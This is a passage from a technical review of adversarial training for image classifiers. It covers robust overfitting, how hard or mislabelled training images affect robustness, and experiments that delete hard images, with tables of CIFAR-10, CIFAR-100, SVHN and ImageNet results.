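In ordinary training, a network can usually train until it fits every training image without losing test accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that prolonged adversarial training can lower robust accuracy on test images. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut but dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They call this decline robust overfitting, and they found it on all four data sets they tried.

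| Data set | Budget (ℓ∞) | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

They picked the best epoch by its accuracy on the test images, which slightly inflates the figures in the "best" column. The final ImageNet figure also varied widely from one epoch to the next. Neither problem could explain drops of 7 or 8 points on the smaller data sets.

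The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from its best epoch. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched the 56.6% robust accuracy that TRADES had reported against the same attack. TRADES itself needed early stopping, since its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end. They also tried smoother learning-rate schedules, penalties on large weights and several kinds of data augmentation, but none of these alone worked significantly better than early stopping. So if a network fully trained without hard images is more robust than one fully trained with them, early stopping might have given the same gain.

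### What the network fits as robustness falls

Liu and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 training set into ten equal groups by difficulty and adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on all of them. They tracked the average loss of the easiest group, the hardest group and two in between. The easiest group's loss fell first. Late in training, the losses of the two hardest tracked groups fell fastest, while the robust test error rose. The order was the same when they trained for 600 epochs instead of 200.

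Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern in a larger network. When they cut the learning rate at epoch 100, robust training accuracy on the 10,000 hardest images began to climb and robust test accuracy began to fall rapidly. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest training images did not change. Test accuracy fell only marginally after the cut with ordinary training. A larger budget in adversarial training steepened both the climb on hard images and the fall in test accuracy.

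Cutting the learning rate could have caused both changes independently, so the timing alone does not prove that fitting hard images reduces robustness. Another experiment by Lee and colleagues is better evidence. They trained a network adversarially on 20,000 images, half of them the hardest and half random, until the learning rate dropped. They then continued training in three separate runs, on all 20,000 images, on the hard half, and on the random half. Robust test accuracy fell in both runs that included the hard images and rose in the run on the random half. The two halves were the same size, so the difference between their results must come from which images the network saw.

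### Training on easy, random or hard images alone

Liu and colleagues also trained networks from the start on sets of only 10,000 images, with 1,000 per class. The sets contained the easiest images, the hardest images or a random selection. With PGD training at 8/255, the random set produced the usual robust overfitting, while the easiest set produced none. Training failed on the hardest set. The network partly fitted its training images, but its robust test accuracy never rose significantly above 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. Other learning rates, a different optimizer and three times as many epochs made no real difference. Results were similar on SVHN with 20,000 images per set.

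Ordinary training on the same hard images gave reasonable test accuracy. At perturbation budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255, the results moved gradually from those of ordinary training towards the failure at 8/255. Difficulty therefore depends heavily on the attacker, as the disagreement between clean and adversarial rankings suggested.

Liu and colleagues conclude that hard images can help a network if it does not train on them for too long. They trained networks on the easiest 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, and on the whole set. With early stopping, each larger set produced a better network, including the full set, which adds the hardest fifth. Without early stopping, larger sets did not always produce better networks. Lee and colleagues did find a gain from deleting hard images when they compared each network at its best epoch, but their networks had already trained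 on the full set for 90 epochs before the deletion. A network could in principle learn something useful from a hard image early in training and then get worse by fitting the image exactly later.

### Why an attack widens the gap

Attacks make hard images much harder but leave easy ones easy. Lee and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier with a weight vector of length 1. Let $d$ be how far an example lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. If all examples have roughly the same length, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the weights is proportional to $1/(1+e^{d})$. An attack of size $\epsilon$ reduces the distance to $d-\epsilon$.

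Without an attack, a hard example at distance 0.5 and an easy one at distance 4 have gradients with relative sizes 0.38 and 0.02. With $\epsilon=1$, these grow to 0.62 and 0.05, so the gap widens from 0.36 to 0.58, almost entirely because the hard example's gradient grows. The theorem guarantees that the gap widens as long as $\epsilon$ is smaller than the average of the two distances. Lee and colleagues measured the error norm, which approximates gradient size, in CIFAR-10 networks. After the learning rate dropped, the norm was small for the 10,000 easiest images at every budget, but it increased significantly with the budget for the 10,000 hardest. Hard images therefore have most of the influence on the weights late in adversarial training.

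This does not yet explain why their influence should be bad for other images. Liu and colleagues offer two theoretical results on that question.

In their linear model, examples of difficulty level $k$ come from a normal distribution with mean $r_k y\eta$, where $y$ is the label ($+1$ or $-1$) and $\eta$ is a fixed direction of length 1. A small $r_k$ puts the two classes close together, so it means hard examples. The developer trains a linear classifier adversarially on examples from a single level $l$ and tests it on all levels, against an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$. With high probability, the robust error is

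$$\sum_k p_k\,P\big(Z>r_k\,g(r_l)-\epsilon\big)$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of test examples at level $k$, $Z$ is a standard normal variable, and $g(r_l)$ is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's learned direction and the correct direction, $\eta$. Harder training examples have a weaker signal relative to their noise, so the classifier learns a worse direction and $g$ is smaller.

Suppose half the test examples have $r=1$ and half have $r=3$, and that training on the easy kind gives $g=0.9$ and training on the hard kind gives $g=0.5$.

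| Trained on | Error without attack | Error with ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy examples | 9.4% | 16.0% |
| Hard examples | 18.8% | 29.8% |

Training on hard examples lowers accuracy by 9.4 points without an attack and 13.8 points with one. Liu and colleagues prove that this drop grows with the attack budget in general, which agrees with their experiments on subsets.

However, the theorem covers only cases with far more dimensions than training examples. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, which have 3,072 dimensions, it applies to at most about 70 training examples. It also compares training on hard examples alone with training on easy ones alone, while the practical question is what happens when hard images are added to a large set of easier ones. The proof also shows that adversarial and ordinary training lead to the same direction in this model, so hard examples reduce clean accuracy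 as well, whereas on CIFAR-10 the hard images improved it.

### Steeper functions

The other result gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant for general nonlinear models. The constant here is the highest rate at which a network's output changes anywhere in its input space, so a network with a large constant may still be robust around most images.

Liu and colleagues extend a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke (2021) to adversarial training. For $n$ examples in $m$ dimensions and a network with a very large number $b$ of parameters, the Lipschitz constant is, with high probability, at least about

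$$\frac{\gamma}{128}\sqrt{\frac{nm}{b\,c\,\log(4WJ/\gamma)}},\qquad \gamma=\sigma_l^2+h^2-C$$

The constants $c$, $W$ and $J$ describe the data distribution, the range of the weights and how strongly the output depends on those weights. The variance of the label given the image, $\sigma_l^2$, represents difficulty. The term $h$ is a lower limit on how much the network's output can change when a training image is perturbed within the budget, and $C$ is the mean squared error on the attacked training images. The bound therefore rises as labels get noisier, as a larger budget raises $h$, and as training reduces $C$.

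With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, a 1% chance of a wrong label gives a variance of about 0.04, and a 10% chance gives 0.36. Suppose one network is trained on each kind of data until $C=0.02$, with $h$ set to zero for simplicity. Then $\gamma$ is 0.02 for the cleaner data and 0.34 for the noisier data, so the network trained on the noisier data must be about 17 times as steep as the other. If its training had stopped at $C=0.1$, $\gamma$ would have been 0.26 and the bound would have been lower. This agrees with the observation that the damage comes late in training.

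The bound predicts the direction of the effect much better than its size. If $b$ equalled $nm$, the expression for the noisier data would be about 0.003 before the division by $\sqrt{c\log(4WJ/\gamma)}$, far too little to make a network vulnerable. "Hard" also has a narrower meaning here, covering only images whose labels are uncertain, while the rankings can also include images that just look unusual, such as a clear photograph of a rare breed.

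Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is NP-hard, so Liu and colleagues estimated upper bounds on it for their networks trained on 10,000 images. The table gives these bounds in units of 10,000.

| Training images | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 5.9 | 6.1 | 14.5 |
| Random | 29.0 | 80.0 | 93.6 |
| Hardest | 72.4 | 117.6 | 567.2 |

The upper limit for the hardest images is 12 times that for the easiest at the smallest budget and 39 times at the largest. With $\ell_2$ attacks, the hardest images again had by far the highest limits, though these did not rise steadily with the budget. The table is only suggestive, because an upper limit can be far above the true value, but it is consistent with the idea that a network has to bend its decision boundary sharply to fit hard images.

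### Learned or memorized?

A network can fit an image by learning patterns that carry over to other images, or by memorizing its label. Lee and colleagues tested which happens with the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training images. They adversarially trained one network on all 50,000 images and another on the 45,000 easier ones. The first reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hard images, and the second got 0%. When they repeated the test with the 5,000 easiest images, the network trained without them still classified a substantial share correctly under attack.

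These results show that the network memorizes hard images in adversarial training, in Feldman and Zhang's sense, though probably less than the results suggest. Feldman and Zhang compared networks trained on random subsets, so when an image was left out, usually only some of the images most similar to it were left out too. Here all the hard images were removed at once, so whole rare subgroups may have disappeared, leaving the second network unable to learn what their members have in common.

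Lee and colleagues go further and assume that a hard image contains no robust features, only non-robust ones and a "memorization feature", which behaves like a robust feature while the network trains on the image but like a non-robust one on new images. They argue that if hard images had robust features, a network could learn those features from the other 45,000 images and would score above 0% on the hard ones.

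The result has other possible explanations. A robust feature that occurs only in hard images would also give 0%, because the second network could not learn it from other images. Wrong labels could also explain the result. If an image of a dog is labeled "cat", its robust features are still those of a dog, so the network classifies it as a dog with or without an attack, which counts as an error. A score of 0% is lower than guessing would give, which suggests that many of these images resemble another class more than their labeled class. The ranking adds to this effect because it selects images that networks repeatedly misclassified.

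Training on hard images alone is a better test of the assumption, because the network can then use whatever these images have in common. Lee and colleagues ran this test at several budgets, using 10,000 images each time, and measured robust accuracy with A³.

| Budget | Easiest: clean | Easiest: robust | Hardest: clean | Hardest: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 78.46% | – | 77.60% | – |
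| 2/255 | 75.66% | 62.00% | 45.47% | 22.54% |
| 4/255 | 69.65% | 51.51% | 32.17% | 9.04% |
| 8/255 | 61.63% | 39.56% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

With ordinary training, the two sets are almost equally useful. Adversarial training at 8/255 on the hard images gives 19.92% clean accuracy and 8.68% robust accuracy. The robust accuracy is slightly lower than a network would get by giving every image the same label. Lee and colleagues did not balance the classes in their sets, which could have caused some of the failure, but Liu and colleagues did and got similar results.

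The assumption that the hardest fifth of the images have no robust feature holds approximately at the usual budget. It fails at 2/255, where the score of 22.54% is more than twice that of guessing, so these images must contain some features that survive a small attack. "No robust feature" should therefore mean no feature that both withstands the given budget and can be learned from 10,000 such images. A larger collection of equally odd pictures might contain enough examples of each kind for a network to learn robust features. Lee and colleagues describe the assumption as supported "to a certain degree" and later let the strength of the robust feature vary from image to image.

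### A model with a memorization feature

Lee and colleagues extend the model of Tsipras and colleagues to show how memorizing hard images could weaken a network. Each example in their model has one potentially robust feature, $d$ non-robust features and one memorization feature. The table shows the average of each feature, and each nonzero entry is the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.

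| Feature | Normal example | Hard example in training | New hard example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | ηy | 0 | 0 |
| Each non-robust feature | βηy | βηy | βηy |
| Memorization | 0 | ηy | βηy |

The attacker's budget $\epsilon$ lies between the two strengths, $\beta\eta<\epsilon<\eta$. Adversarial training on $m$ normal and $n$ hard examples gives every non-robust feature a weight of zero, as in the original model. The robust feature gets a weight of $m/\sqrt{m^2+n^2}$, and the memorization feature gets $n/\sqrt{m^2+n^2}$. The classifier adds a constant $b$ to the weighted sum and outputs the sign of the result.

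Lee and colleagues then prove in two theorems that, as $n$ grows, robust accuracy falls on both new normal and new hard examples, while clean accuracy falls on the normal ones and rises on the hard ones. Using an approximation, they also find that overall clean accuracy rises if $n^3\leq\beta m^3$, so hard examples should help it when they are a minority. These findings all match the direction of the CIFAR-10 results.

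The proofs depend on $b$ in a way that weakens them. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, clean accuracy on new hard examples is

$$\tfrac12\big[\Phi(\beta\eta+g)+\Phi(\beta\eta-g)\big],\qquad g=\frac{b\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}{n}$$

For robust accuracy, $\beta\eta-\epsilon$ replaces $\beta\eta$. The number of hard examples appears only in $g$, and $g$ is zero when $b$ is zero. The formulas for normal examples have the same form, with $\eta$ in place of $\beta\eta$ and $m$ in place of the $n$ under the fraction line. Here are the results for $\eta=1.5$, $\beta\eta=0.5$, $\epsilon=1$ and $m=9$:

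| Accuracy on new examples | b = 0.1, n = 1 | b = 0.1, n = 3 | b = 0, any n > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, clean | 63.1% | 68.3% | 69.1% |
| Hard, robust | 36.9% | 31.7% | 30.9% |
| Normal, clean | 93.22% | 93.21% | 93.32% |
| Normal, robust | 69.06% | 69.05% | 69.15% |

When $b=0$, the number of hard examples does not affect any of the four accuracies. Lee and colleagues state the condition $b\neq 0$ in their proofs, though not in the theorems, and they do not explain why $b$ would be non-zero. The model's two classes are equally common and mirror images of each other, so the training loss is lowest at $b=0$.

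The table also shows that the theorem about hard examples describes a shift from a constant answer to one that depends on the memorization feature. When the training set contains almost no hard examples, this feature has hardly any weight and $b$ determines the answer. The classifier then gives every new hard example the same label, which is right half the time with or without an attack. As $n$ grows, the answer depends more on the memorization feature and less on $b$. Robust accuracy falls from 50% towards 30.9% because an attacker can exploit this feature but not a constant answer.

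This cannot have happened on CIFAR-10, because robust accuracy on hard images was already 0% without them in the training set, and adding them could not lower it. If hard test images behave the same way, the gain from removing hard training images must have come from the other test images. But in the model, tripling the number of hard examples lowers accuracy on the normal ones by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

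The derivation also assumes that an attacker cannot change a feature that is absent from an example. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the attacker can change every feature by up to $\epsilon$. If the attacker could do this at test time against the classifier above, with $b=0$, robust accuracy on normal examples would be $\Phi(\eta-\epsilon(1+n/m))$. It would fall from 65.1% at $n=1$ to 56.6% at $n=3$, while clean accuracy would stay at 93.3%. Patterns that the network memorized for a few odd images would give the attacker another way to change its answer on ordinary ones. This is a plausible explanation of the CIFAR-10 results, but it is inconsistent in this model because the attacker has this freedom only at test time. If the attacker also had it during training, the same derivation would give the memorization feature no weight in either case. A linear classifier must use a feature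 for all examples or for none. A deep network has more freedom to treat one image as an exception, so a model that explains the harm would probably have to be nonlinear.

### Wrong labels and unusual images

An experiment with random labels supports the memorization account better than the theorems do. Lee and colleagues compared three adversarially trained networks. One was trained on all of CIFAR-10 with its true labels, one on the same images but with random labels for the 5,000 hardest, and one without those 5,000 images.

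| The 5,000 hardest images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (A³) |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 86.82% | 46.07% |
| Random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% |
| Removed | 85.99% | 48.81% |

Replacing the true labels with random ones lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by only 0.4. For robustness, the correct labels of these images were hardly better than random ones, and removing the images was better than keeping them with either set of labels. TRADES gave nearly the same robust accuracies. These results are from the end of training, after robust overfitting has lowered robust accuracy, so the 2.7-point gain would probably be smaller with early stopping.

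A network can fit noisy labels perfectly and still do well on clean test images, which is called benign overfitting. The theoretical paper *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) gives conditions on the data under which any classifier that fits the noisy labels perfectly is vulnerable to attack. It also constructs a case in which a classifier that doesn't fit the wrong labels can have high clean and robust accuracy, but every classifier with no training error must have low robust accuracy.

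For example, suppose that examples are spread evenly along a line of length 1 and all belong to the positive class, but five random training examples are mislabeled as negative. The attacker can move an example by 0.01.

1. Ordinary training can fit the five labels with five tiny negative intervals. Clean error is practically zero.
2. Any example within 0.01 of such an interval is vulnerable. The five zones, each 0.02 wide, cover about 10% of the line, so robust error is about 10%.
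3. Adversarial training must give the wrong answer throughout the attacker's range around each of the five points. Clean error is now about 10%. The attacker can also push in examples from up to 0.01 outside each wrong zone, so five stretches of 0.04 each are vulnerable and robust error is about 20%.

Fitting the same wrong labels does more damage under adversarial training, because the network has to predict the wrong label for every perturbation of the image within the budget. By Yang and colleagues' measurements, however, CIFAR-10 images with different labels are too far apart for this region to matter directly, so any harm has to come from how the network adjusts its boundary elsewhere to fit the mislabelled image. *How benign is benign overfitting?* allows for this, because it shows that the choice of representation, which determines the shape of the boundary, can affect robust accuracy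 even when it does not affect clean accuracy.

Researchers have disagreed about whether adversarial training fits wrong labels. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) cites earlier work in which adversarial training did not memorize such labels. According to Lee and colleagues, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues (2021) found that TRADES could fit completely random labels, but that PGD training broke down once the share of random labels passed a certain threshold. The stage of training presumably matters as well as the method, since Liu and colleagues' networks fitted hard images only in the later epochs. A developer who stops early might therefore see little memorization.

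Wrong labels are unlikely to be the main cause on CIFAR-10, where few images have them. In the experiments of *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, human labelling mistakes also reduced robustness less than uniformly random errors at the same rate. An unusual image with a correct label could reduce robustness in much the same way as a wrong label. If the attack can erase the few signs that a blurred shape is a cat, the network must still classify every version of the image the attack can produce as a cat, and it may do so by using patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of dogs.

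When Lee and colleagues removed the 5,000 hardest images, clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points. Wrong labels alone would not explain this drop either, so some of those images must have been useful.

The classes of the removed images may also matter. The hardest images in the ranking of Lee and colleagues come mostly from five animal classes (bird, cat, deer, dog and frog). Their adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 35.98% on these classes and 67.62% on the other five. Removing the hardest images therefore also makes the network less likely to predict classes such as cat or bird, and that alone could make a truck or a ship near the boundary with one of those classes harder to attack.

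## Experiments that delete hard images

Deleting hard images raised robust accuracy in some experiments, changed almost nothing in others, and did harm in a few. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of network, difficulty score and attack. The baseline also matters, because some researchers compare the reduced training set with the full one and others compare it with a random subset of the same size.

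Lee and colleagues trained a large network, WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs. At epoch 90, ten epochs before the first cut in the learning rate, they deleted the images that the network had misclassified most often and continued training on the rest. They tested each network at its best epoch with A³. Dong and colleagues trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, and left out the images with the lowest learning stability from the start. They also tested at the best epoch, but with AutoAttack.

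Ramesh and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on the images with the lowest average input gradient norm, a selection method they call EasyCore. They compared these networks with others trained on random subsets of equal size, using 20-step PGD as the attack.

Each pair of figures in the table below gives the result for the comparison network first, then for the network trained without the deleted images. All results are for CIFAR-10. The attack budget is 8/255, except in the last two rows, where it is 0.8/255.

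| Experiment | Training | Deleted | Compared with | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | PGD | hardest 10% | all images | 87.19% → 86.44% | 51.80% → 52.56% |
| Lee and colleagues | PGD | hardest 20% | all images | 87.19% → 84.70% | 51.80% → 53.36% |
| Lee and colleagues | PGD | easiest 20% | all images | 87.19% → 87.27% | 51.80% → 49.71% |
| Lee and colleagues | TRADES | hardest 10% | all images | 85.66% → 84.07% | 54.08% → 54.64% |
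| Dong and colleagues | PGD | hardest 20% | all images | 83.92% → 82.26% | 48.12% → 48.24% |
| Dong and colleagues | TRADES | hardest 20% | all images | 81.73% → 78.16% | 48.18% → 49.35% |
| Ramesh and colleagues | TRADES | hardest 40% | random 60% | 78.07% → 79.45% | 46.27% → 48.01% |
| Ramesh and colleagues | ordinary | hardest 40% | random 60% | 93.30% → 89.57% | 49.51% → 56.11% |
| Ramesh and colleagues | ordinary | hardest 80% | random 20% | 84.56% → 77.40% | 54.53% → 51.71% |

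### What each deletion costs

When Lee and colleagues deleted the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training images, their network correctly classified 75 fewer of the 10,000 test images when they were unaltered and 76 more when they were attacked. Deleting the next 5,000 lowered the first count by another 174 and raised the second by another 80. Clean accuracy therefore fell by about 1 point for each point of robust accuracy gained in the first step, and by about 2.2 points in the second.

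This calculation assumes that both deletions used the same set-up. Lee and colleagues describe the set-up only for the smaller deletion, but the network trained on the full data has the same accuracies in both comparisons, so the two results probably come from the same series of experiments.

Even at the lower rate, deletion loses a lot of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy gained. With TRADES and all 50,000 images, the same kind of network reached 85.66% clean and 54.08% robust accuracy, both higher than with PGD training without the 10,000 hardest images. Switching from PGD training to TRADES lowered clean accuracy by about 0.7 points for each point of robust accuracy gained. Deletion loses even more per point gained under TRADES, where removing the hardest 10% lowered clean accuracy by 1.59 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.56, a loss of 2.8 points for each point gained.

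Lee and colleagues tried deleting hard images, up to 35% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Robust accuracy rose until about 20% had been deleted, then began to fall. The turning point changed with the attack budget, and they conclude that finding the best share to delete for a given data set and budget is impractical.

With PGD training, Dong and colleagues removed up to 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 and 50% of Tiny-ImageNet, hardest images first, and robust accuracy fell by less than one point. Random deletion reduced it rapidly. The CIFAR-100 result is less impressive than it looks, because robust accuracy there is only about half that on CIFAR-10, so a one-point loss is proportionally larger. Dong and colleagues used deletion to study what hard images do, and do not recommend it as a method because it lowers clean accuracy.

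Lee and colleagues also repeated the 10% deletion at smaller perturbation budgets, using the same budget to train and test each network. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with robust accuracy measured under A³.

| Budget | PGD training: clean | PGD training: robust | TRADES: clean | TRADES: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | −0.75 | +0.76 | −1.59 | +0.56 |
| 4/255 | −0.54 | +0.68 | −1.24 | −0.18 |
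| 2/255 | −1.22 | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.60 |

At a perturbation budget of 2/255, deleting hard images lowered both clean and robust accuracy with both methods. This fits the earlier finding that a network can learn some robustness from the hardest images alone at 2/255 but not at 8/255, so deleting them at the smaller budget removes useful training data.

Deletion should then work better at larger training budgets, and Dong and colleagues found that it did. When they raised the training budget to 12/255 but kept the test budget at 8/255, removing the hardest 20% of images from PGD training improved clean accuracy from 76.08% to 77.85% and robust accuracy from 48.95% to 49.22%. These gains came only in a network whose clean accuracy had already dropped by about 8 points because of the larger training budget.

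### Comparison with a random subset

Deleting hard images makes the training set both smaller and easier. Training a network on a random subset of the same size would separate the two effects, but Lee and colleagues did not do this. They did delete the 10,000 easiest images, which lowered robust accuracy by 2.09 points, so the choice of images clearly matters. Deleting random images would presumably have given a result between those for deleting hard images and deleting easy ones.

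Deletion looks much better when the comparison is with random subsets. Ramesh and colleagues used TRADES to train on subsets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with four subset sizes and two training budgets for each dataset. The easy subset gave higher clean and robust accuracy than the random one in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception was clean accuracy with 5% of CIFAR-10. With 60% of CIFAR-100, the easy subset gave 50.25% clean accuracy and 25.53% robust accuracy, compared with 47.54% and 22.40% for the random subset. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the easy subset gave higher clean and robust accuracy with 5% or 20% of the images, but with 40% its robust accuracy was 1.1 points lower.

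These results are consistent with the trade-off calculated above, because the comparison network here was also trained on a reduced set. If 20,000 CIFAR-10 images must be removed, the hard ones are the better choice. The results don't show whether a developer who can train on the full set should remove any images, because the tables of Ramesh and colleagues include no network trained on that set.

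In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, clean accuracy was 2.6 points lower without the hardest fifth of the images than without the easiest fifth, which suggests that deleting hard images should reduce clean accuracy more than random deletion does. Ramesh and colleagues found that it reduced clean accuracy less. The results may differ because Ramesh and colleagues used smaller subsets, and easy examples tend to be more useful when data are scarce. They also used a different difficulty score and trained on the subsets from the start, whereas Lee and colleagues deleted the hard images after the network had seen them for 90 epochs.

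Saving time is a good reason to delete images, since adversarial training takes longer with more of them. A small subset used in place of a full training set is called a coreset. Ramesh and colleagues compared EasyCore with a method by Dolatabadi and colleagues (2021) that picks images whose combined gradients approximate those of the full set. With 60% of CIFAR-10, choosing the subset once gave 75.09% clean and 44.27% robust accuracy, which is worse than a random subset. Choosing a new subset every 20 epochs did better than EasyCore when the subsets were very small. With 5% of CIFAR-10, it gave 56.54% clean and 30.74% robust accuracy, while EasyCore gave 48.77% and 28.41%. However, Ramesh and colleagues left out the method's usual opening phase of training on all the data, so the comparison does not show the method at its best.

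The results with ordinary training need more caution. Ramesh and colleagues attacked these CIFAR networks with a budget of 8/2550, or 0.8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Ordinary image files store only whole numbers, so they could not record such a change. At the usual budget, PGD reduces an ordinarily trained network's accuracy to about 0%, so differences between training sets could not be measured. They can be measured at the smaller budget, but an attack that small tests only whether images lie extremely close to the decision boundary.

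At that budget, training on the easiest 60% of CIFAR-10 gave 6.6 points more robust accuracy than training on a random 60%, but 3.7 points less clean accuracy. With 40% kept, the robust gain shrank to 2.3 points and the clean loss grew to 6.4. With 20% kept, the easy subset was worse on both measures. Results were steadier on CIFAR-100, where Ramesh and colleagues kept 20% to 60% of the images. The easy subsets gained 5 to 7.5 points of robust accuracy and lost 1.8 to 3.3 points of clean accuracy. On the full ImageNet, in a single run at half this budget, the easiest 40% gained 3.4 points of robust accuracy and lost 2.5 points of clean accuracy.

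The random subsets in this experiment also show why a control of the same size matters. A random 20% of CIFAR-10 gave 54.53% robust accuracy, about 5 points more than the 49.51% from a random 60%. Someone who deleted hard images and compared the result only with a larger set might therefore credit the whole gain to the choice of images.

In one comparison, Ramesh and colleagues included a network trained on all the data and sorted the CIFAR-10 images by difficulty before attacking them. The network trained on the easiest 60% was more robust on easy images, in both the training and test sets, than the networks trained on all the data or on a random 60%.

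### Early stopping and the moment of deletion

Results from the end of training exaggerate the gain in robust accuracy. In the random-label experiment of Lee and colleagues, deletion with PGD training gained 2.7 points in the final networks, but deleting the same number of images gained only 0.76 at the best epoch. With TRADES, deletion raised robust accuracy by 2.09 points in the final networks and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.12. At the best epoch, it raised robust accuracy by 0.56 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.59.

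The two experiments also differ in when the images were deleted, but robust overfitting probably explains most of the difference in their results. Stopping training at the best epoch helped more than deleting images. The PGD network trained on all the images reached 51.80% at its best epoch, while the other network, trained without the hardest 5,000, ended at 48.81%.

Dong and colleagues measured robust overfitting by comparing the best and final epochs. On CIFAR-10, it disappeared when they deleted the hardest 30% or so of images under PGD training, or about the hardest 50% under TRADES. Deleting the same shares at random did not remove it. Deleting hard images therefore partly addresses the same problem as early stopping, so a test of deletion should measure what it adds to early stopping.

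Deleting hard images may add nothing when training is stopped early, since Liu and colleagues' early-stopped networks did best with the full training set on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Dong and colleagues, who also used a ResNet-18 and PGD training, measured a gain of only 0.12 points from deleting the hardest 20%. With TRADES they gained 1.17 points, but another of their tables lists 48.58% instead of 48.18% for what appears to be the same full-data network, which would reduce the gain to 0.77 points.

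The effect of network size is unclear. Dong and colleagues trained WideResNets of different depths with PGD at 12/255, deleting the hardest 20% of images each time. Deletion helped less as the networks grew, and it lowered robust accuracy for the largest, WideResNet-34-10. They suggest that small networks struggle most with hard adversarial examples. Yet Lee and colleagues gained 1.56 points with a WideResNet-28-10, which is nearly as large.

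The timing of the deletion could explain this, because the network of Lee and colleagues had already trained on the hard images for 90 epochs. A large network that never sees these images gets neither the benefit nor the harm of training on them. The two groups also used different scores and training budgets, so testing this explanation requires an experiment that changes only the timing.

Lee and colleagues saw a slight gain in clean accuracy after removing hard images late in ordinary training, unlike the losses in the main table. Their training set consisted of the 5,000 hardest images in CIFAR-10 and 5,000 random ones. The hardest tenth of CIFAR-10 thus made up at least half of the set, and deleting it brought the mixture closer to that of the test set. Images this hard make up only a tenth of the full training set, and presumably of the test set, and deleting them from the full training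 set lowered clean accuracy. The small experiment shows that hard images do harm when they are heavily over-represented, which is rare in practice.

### The attack used for testing

A weak attack can reverse the result. Lee and colleagues tested each network with both PGD and A³. They repeated the 10% deletion on CIFAR-100, SVHN and STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images in ten classes. All changes in the table are in percentage points, at a budget of 8/255.

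| Data set | Training | Clean | Robust, PGD attack | Robust, A³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | −0.75 | −0.26 | +0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | −1.59 | −0.42 | +0.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | −0.60 | −0.18 | +0.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | −0.17 | +0.34 | +0.96 |
| SVHN | PGD | −0.28 | +2.64 | +5.67 |
| SVHN | TRADES | −0.30 | +1.13 | +0.33 |
| STL-10 | PGD | −0.20 | −1.22 | +0.03 |
| STL-10 | TRADES | −1.01 | +1.12 | +1.75 |

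Deleting hard images raised robust accuracy under A³ in all eight cases, though one gain was negligible. Under PGD, it lowered robust accuracy in four of the eight, including both CIFAR-10 cases. A researcher who used only PGD would have concluded that deletion makes both clean and robust accuracy worse on CIFAR-10.

The large gain on SVHN with PGD training is probably misleading, because deletion may have helped only because the full-data network had trained badly. That network scored 52.88% under PGD and 35.20% under A³, an unusually wide gap. Rice and colleagues had reached 61.0% with PGD training under a similar attack, and TRADES on the same data scored 47.46% under A³.

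PGD seems to overestimate the robustness of networks trained on hard images. Dong and colleagues compared training on all of CIFAR-10 with training without the hardest 20%, repeating the experiment five times. Networks trained on the full set appeared about 2 points more robust under PGD, whether the attack took ten steps or a thousand. Under two attacks that do not use gradients, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Under AutoAttack, and under an attack prepared on a different network, the networks trained without the hardest images could even appear more robust. The problem was specific to hard images: when a random 20% was removed instead, networks trained on the full set were more robust under every attack.

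Dong and colleagues suspect that hard images from similar classes distort the loss surface and misdirect gradient-based attacks. To test this, they trained a network on 10,000 easy images and added a few hundred hard ones. Adding only hard airplane images or only hard ship images barely widened the gap between PGD and AutoAttack. Adding both widened it substantially, mostly on ships. Easy images of both classes did not have this effect, nor did hard images of less similar classes, such as airplanes and horses.

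The problem is most visible in methods that emphasize hard images. GAIRAT, a form of adversarial training, gives more weight to images that PGD can break in few steps. In tests by Dong and colleagues, it appeared to raise robust accuracy from 52.07% to 59.51% under PGD, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.12% to 32.34%.

This may also explain why Liu and colleagues found the full training set best. Their finding comes from curves that track robust accuracy throughout training, which they probably measured with PGD because running AutoAttack after every epoch would take very long. An advantage of one or two percentage points for the full set under PGD could disappear under a stronger attack.

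### Which classes lose images

Lee and colleagues tested whether it matters that hard images are concentrated in a few classes. They trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 after deleting 10% of the training images, either the hardest 5,000 overall or the hardest 500 of each class. They made this comparison with four difficulty scores.

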